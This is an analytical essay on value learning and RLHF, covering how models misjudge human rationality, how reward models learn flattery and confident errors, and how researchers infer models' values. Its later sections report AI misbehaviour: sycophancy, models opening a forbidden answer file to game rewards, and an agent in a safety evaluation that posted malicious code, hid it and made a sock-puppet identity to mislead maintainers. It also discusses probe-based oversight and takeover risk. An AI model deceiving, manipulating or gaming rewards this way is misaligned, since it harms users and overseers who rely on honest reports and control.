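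For value learning, the memory test matters much more than whether Centaur thinks like a person. A system that separates preferences from mistakes needs an accurate model of the limits of human abilities. If it assumed that people could remember 256 digits, it would infer that someone who forgot the last item on a shopping list hadn't wanted it.

A language model that hasn't been trained on psychology experiments may systematically overestimate how rational people are. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues asked several leading models to simulate and predict people's choices between gambles, then compared the results with a large dataset of real choices. The models' answers were closer to expected value theory, which says that people choose the option with the highest average payoff, than to what people did.

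Suppose someone can have $45 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $50 on average, but plenty of people would take the $45. A model that assumes people maximise their average winnings will predict that they gamble. Anyone using that model to interpret a choice of the $45 has to attribute it to what the person wants, just as an observer who assumes perfect planning treats every mistake as a preference.

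Liu and colleagues also tested the models on a dataset in which people had inferred others' preferences from their choices. The models' inferences correlated highly with people's. The researchers suggest this is because people also assume that others are more rational than they really are. If so, the models have learned people's theory of human behaviour, including its errors, and are worse at predicting the behaviour itself. This is a plausible result of learning from text, because most writing about decisions is somebody's account of them.

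The models in that study date from 2024, so it can't establish what the models of 2026 assume about people. Those assumptions could have become more or less accurate since then. Centaur shows that training a language model on people's real choices makes it better at predicting them. But much of the recent training of frontier systems rewards success at tasks, which doesn't teach them to predict failure. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that language models acted as "consistent, rational, and outcome-driven agents" in psychological decision tasks and did not decide the way people do. This concerns the models' own choices, though, and a model that chooses well may still be able to predict people's mistakes, as a good chess player can predict a beginner's.

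### What a reward model copies

Developers add a second human model when they fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers. The reward model learns what people approve of, and people sometimes approve of an answer because it flatters them or sounds confident.

Suppose an honest answer and a flattering one are equally common at first, and raters prefer the flattering one 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then puts its score ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, above the honest one's. If λ is the strength of RLHF's penalty for drifting away from the original system, the best policy satisfies

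odds of flattering after training = odds before × exp(score difference / λ).

With λ = 1, the system flatters people 60% of the time, the same rate at which raters prefer it. With λ = 0.1, the odds of flattery rise to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the system flatters people 98% of the time. The raters' preference is mild and the reward model represents it without error, yet the system flatters people almost every time.

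People do seem to prefer flattering answers. Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A reward model trained on those ratings would have learned to prefer the answers that made people less willing to reconcile.

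Flattery in training data can have this effect even if nobody intends it. Booth explains in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the method that made chatbots well-mannered in 2022 can also make them "pathologically agreeable", to the point of reinforcing users' delusions.

A reward model can learn to favour confident errors in much the same way. Suppose 45% of raters check the facts and choose a correct but hesitant answer, while the other 55% don't check and choose a wrong but fluent one. A reward model that pools their choices will score the wrong answer higher, because nothing in the data marks the careful raters' choices as more reliable.

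Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), measured the effect of RLHF on evaluators who had only a few minutes for each answer. After the training, evaluators approved of the models' answers more, but the models had not become better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about a long text and by 18% on programming problems. The cause here is lack of time, but Lang and colleagues derived a similar result for evaluators who see only part of what happened.

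A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so it may already contain the information that the fluent answer is wrong. But training adjusts the network only to predict which answer the rater chose. When a rater was fooled, that means scoring the wrong answer higher, even if the network contains the information that it is wrong. This is the diamond problem with a rater in place of the camera. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton similarly distinguished a system whose answers people like from one that pursues the goals they intended.

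### Turning the inference on the model itself

If people can't be sure what goals a language model has acquired, they can treat it as the demonstrator and run IRL on it. In some ways a model is a much better subject than a person. Researchers can put the same model into thousands of situations, wipe its memory between them, and in many cases compute the exact probability of anything it might have written. Amin and Singh's observer needed to change an agent's environment to learn what the agent wanted, and researchers can do that with a language model.

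In *Insights from the Inverse* (2025), Joselowitz and colleagues treated the outputs of language models trained to avoid toxic language as demonstrations, and looked for a reward function that would explain them. The best recovered reward function predicted people's preferences more than 80% of the time. But quite different reward functions could explain the same outputs, as the theory of identifiability predicts, and avoiding toxicity was a goal the researchers already knew to look for.

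*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) narrows the search by using a model of human politeness from psychology. For example, someone asks what you thought of a cake they baked, and you have to decide what to say when you would give it one star out of five.

The psychological model gives a simple speaker two aims. The informational value of a remark is the logarithm of the probability that the listener, having heard it, assigns to your true opinion. Its social value is the number of stars the listener will think you gave. A number φ between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

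value of a remark = φ × informational value + (1 − φ) × social value.

Suppose the listener gives the one-star opinion a probability of 0.8 after hearing "terrible", 0.3 after "not amazing" and 0.02 after "good", and expects 1.2, 2.2 and 4 stars respectively. The values of the three remarks are then:

| Remark | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.45 | φ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | **−0.08** | 0.56 | 0.92 |
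| "not amazing" | −0.86 | **0.67** | 1.52 |
| "good" | −3.12 | 0.44 | **2.42** |

A blunt speaker says the cake was terrible, one who mostly wants to please says it was good, and one in between says it was not amazing. An observer can infer φ, which reflects how the speaker balances bluntness against pleasing the listener, from the remarks the speaker favours.

Real speakers also care how they come across, so the full model adds a speaker who wants to inform, to please, and to seem to have a particular φ. This speaker chooses by the exponential formula. The observer fits a weight for each aim, the φ that the speaker wants to project, and a number that serves as β. The weights are shares of a fixed total, which prevents the usual confusion between strong preferences and careful choices.

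Murthy and colleagues gave models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same stories used with people in the original experiment, with eight possible remarks to choose from. With no special instructions, the models that reasoned before answering projected a balance that favored informativeness more than the balance projected by those that didn't. A small amount of reasoning raised φ by about 0.23, and more reasoning had no further effect.

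The models also reacted more strongly than people when told what to aim for. People projected a φ of 0.49 when told to be informative and 0.37 when told to be kind, and the gap for the models was much larger. When told to make the listener feel good, the models showed a pattern that Murthy and colleagues had predicted for flattery, with low fitted weights on informing and on pleasing the listener and a high weight on seeming kind. The change was sharpest between models that didn't reason and those that reasoned a little.

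These fits are less precise than they appear. The fitted model's average squared error was 0.03 on answers that Murthy and colleagues had held back, but the same model with random settings had an error of only 0.06. They also point out that the aims in a model of human politeness may not be those that best describe a machine.

The main figures average over two kinds of question. Some asked what a speaker in the story would probably say, and others put the language model in the speaker's place. If a model predicts that people will call a bad cake "not amazing", that shows it has learned about tact, but doesn't show how it would talk to users itself.

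Murthy and colleagues then followed two smaller open models, Qwen and Llama, through training on feedback. They tested all eight combinations of the two models, two training methods and two sets of comparisons. One set emphasised truthfulness and following instructions, and the other emphasised helpfulness and harmlessness. Most of the change in the fitted values happened in the first quarter of training. The feedback shifted both models in the expected directions but didn't make their values converge. The fitted weight on informing people was higher for Qwen than for Llama with either set of comparisons.

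This supports part of the hopeful view, since a model's values seem to depend heavily on what it learned before the feedback stage. Murthy and colleagues cite another 2026 study, which traced biases in reward models to the pretrained models they were built from. But nobody deliberately made Qwen and Llama differ in how honest they are about cakes. If pretraining supplies human values, it gives each model a somewhat different mixture. It is also hard to say how much of the difference comes from pretraining, because each developer had already instruction-trained its model before the experiment.

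### What a system's behaviour serves

Christiano helped invent RLHF, but he has become pessimistic about what it produces. In his Hinton Lectures, he argued that current training produces systems that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that these systems will carry this aim from training into the real world.

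One of his examples, reported by Field, comes from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent based on Claude posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub while trying to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainers stood in its way, it hid what it had done. It also created a second identity, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable.

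A system with a poor model of people could not have done this. The trick depends on knowing that maintainers take a request more seriously if several users seem to want it, and that they would object if they knew the truth. So the agent had, in effect, predicted well how maintainers would judge the request if they were informed and if they were misled, and it used that difference to mislead them.

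It is harder to establish whether such a system "wants" a high score. In many tests, getting the score and completing the task are the same thing, so either aim would explain the behaviour. This is the same identifiability problem that arose with commuters. Booth describes an experiment by the company Goodfire that comes closer to separating the two aims. Goodfire gave AI models mathematical puzzles along with a file that contained the answers, and told them not to open it. Because ordinary training rewarded correct answers however the models got them, the models learned to open the file almost every time, even though the instruction was simple and available to them.

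Goodfire's remedy uses what models have learned about human concepts. Researchers can train a small detector, called a probe, to recognise the network activity that goes with a concept such as cheating. Goodfire included probe signals in the reward, so a model lost reward for cheating even if its answer was right. The company reports that this sharply reduced cheating and, in early tests, could also make models less likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. If these results hold up, a concept learned from human text would have helped control the model's behaviour, as the hopeful view requires.

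So far Goodfire has tried the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading systems. The method also works only on concepts that researchers have already found inside the network. Christiano warns that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. A model penalised for setting off a probe might learn to be honest, or it might learn to cheat in ways the probe doesn't detect.

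Optimists reply that developers don't have to get this right the first time. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, told Transformer that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models. Garriga-Alonso thinks alignment is easier than people expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". This argument relies on correcting systems that behave wrongly. It would work even if pretraining had given them no values at all, but it requires people to notice the failures. Leike himself says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't yet superhuman.

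Christiano expects that stage to end soon. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he says RLHF "will probably break down at some point" and predicts that people will need AI systems to check other AI systems, because large parts of the work will become too hard to follow. He also thinks an AI takeover within three years is a serious risk, though he stresses that any probability he gives is subjective. Thezvi's account includes possibilities that don't end badly, such as a system getting its high score and then stopping, a system holding back because of the risks, or people noticing the trouble while they can still reverse it.

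In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises his view that better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution themselves. Developers would presumably train those systems to produce solutions that score well, and someone would have to tell working solutions from ones that only look convincing.
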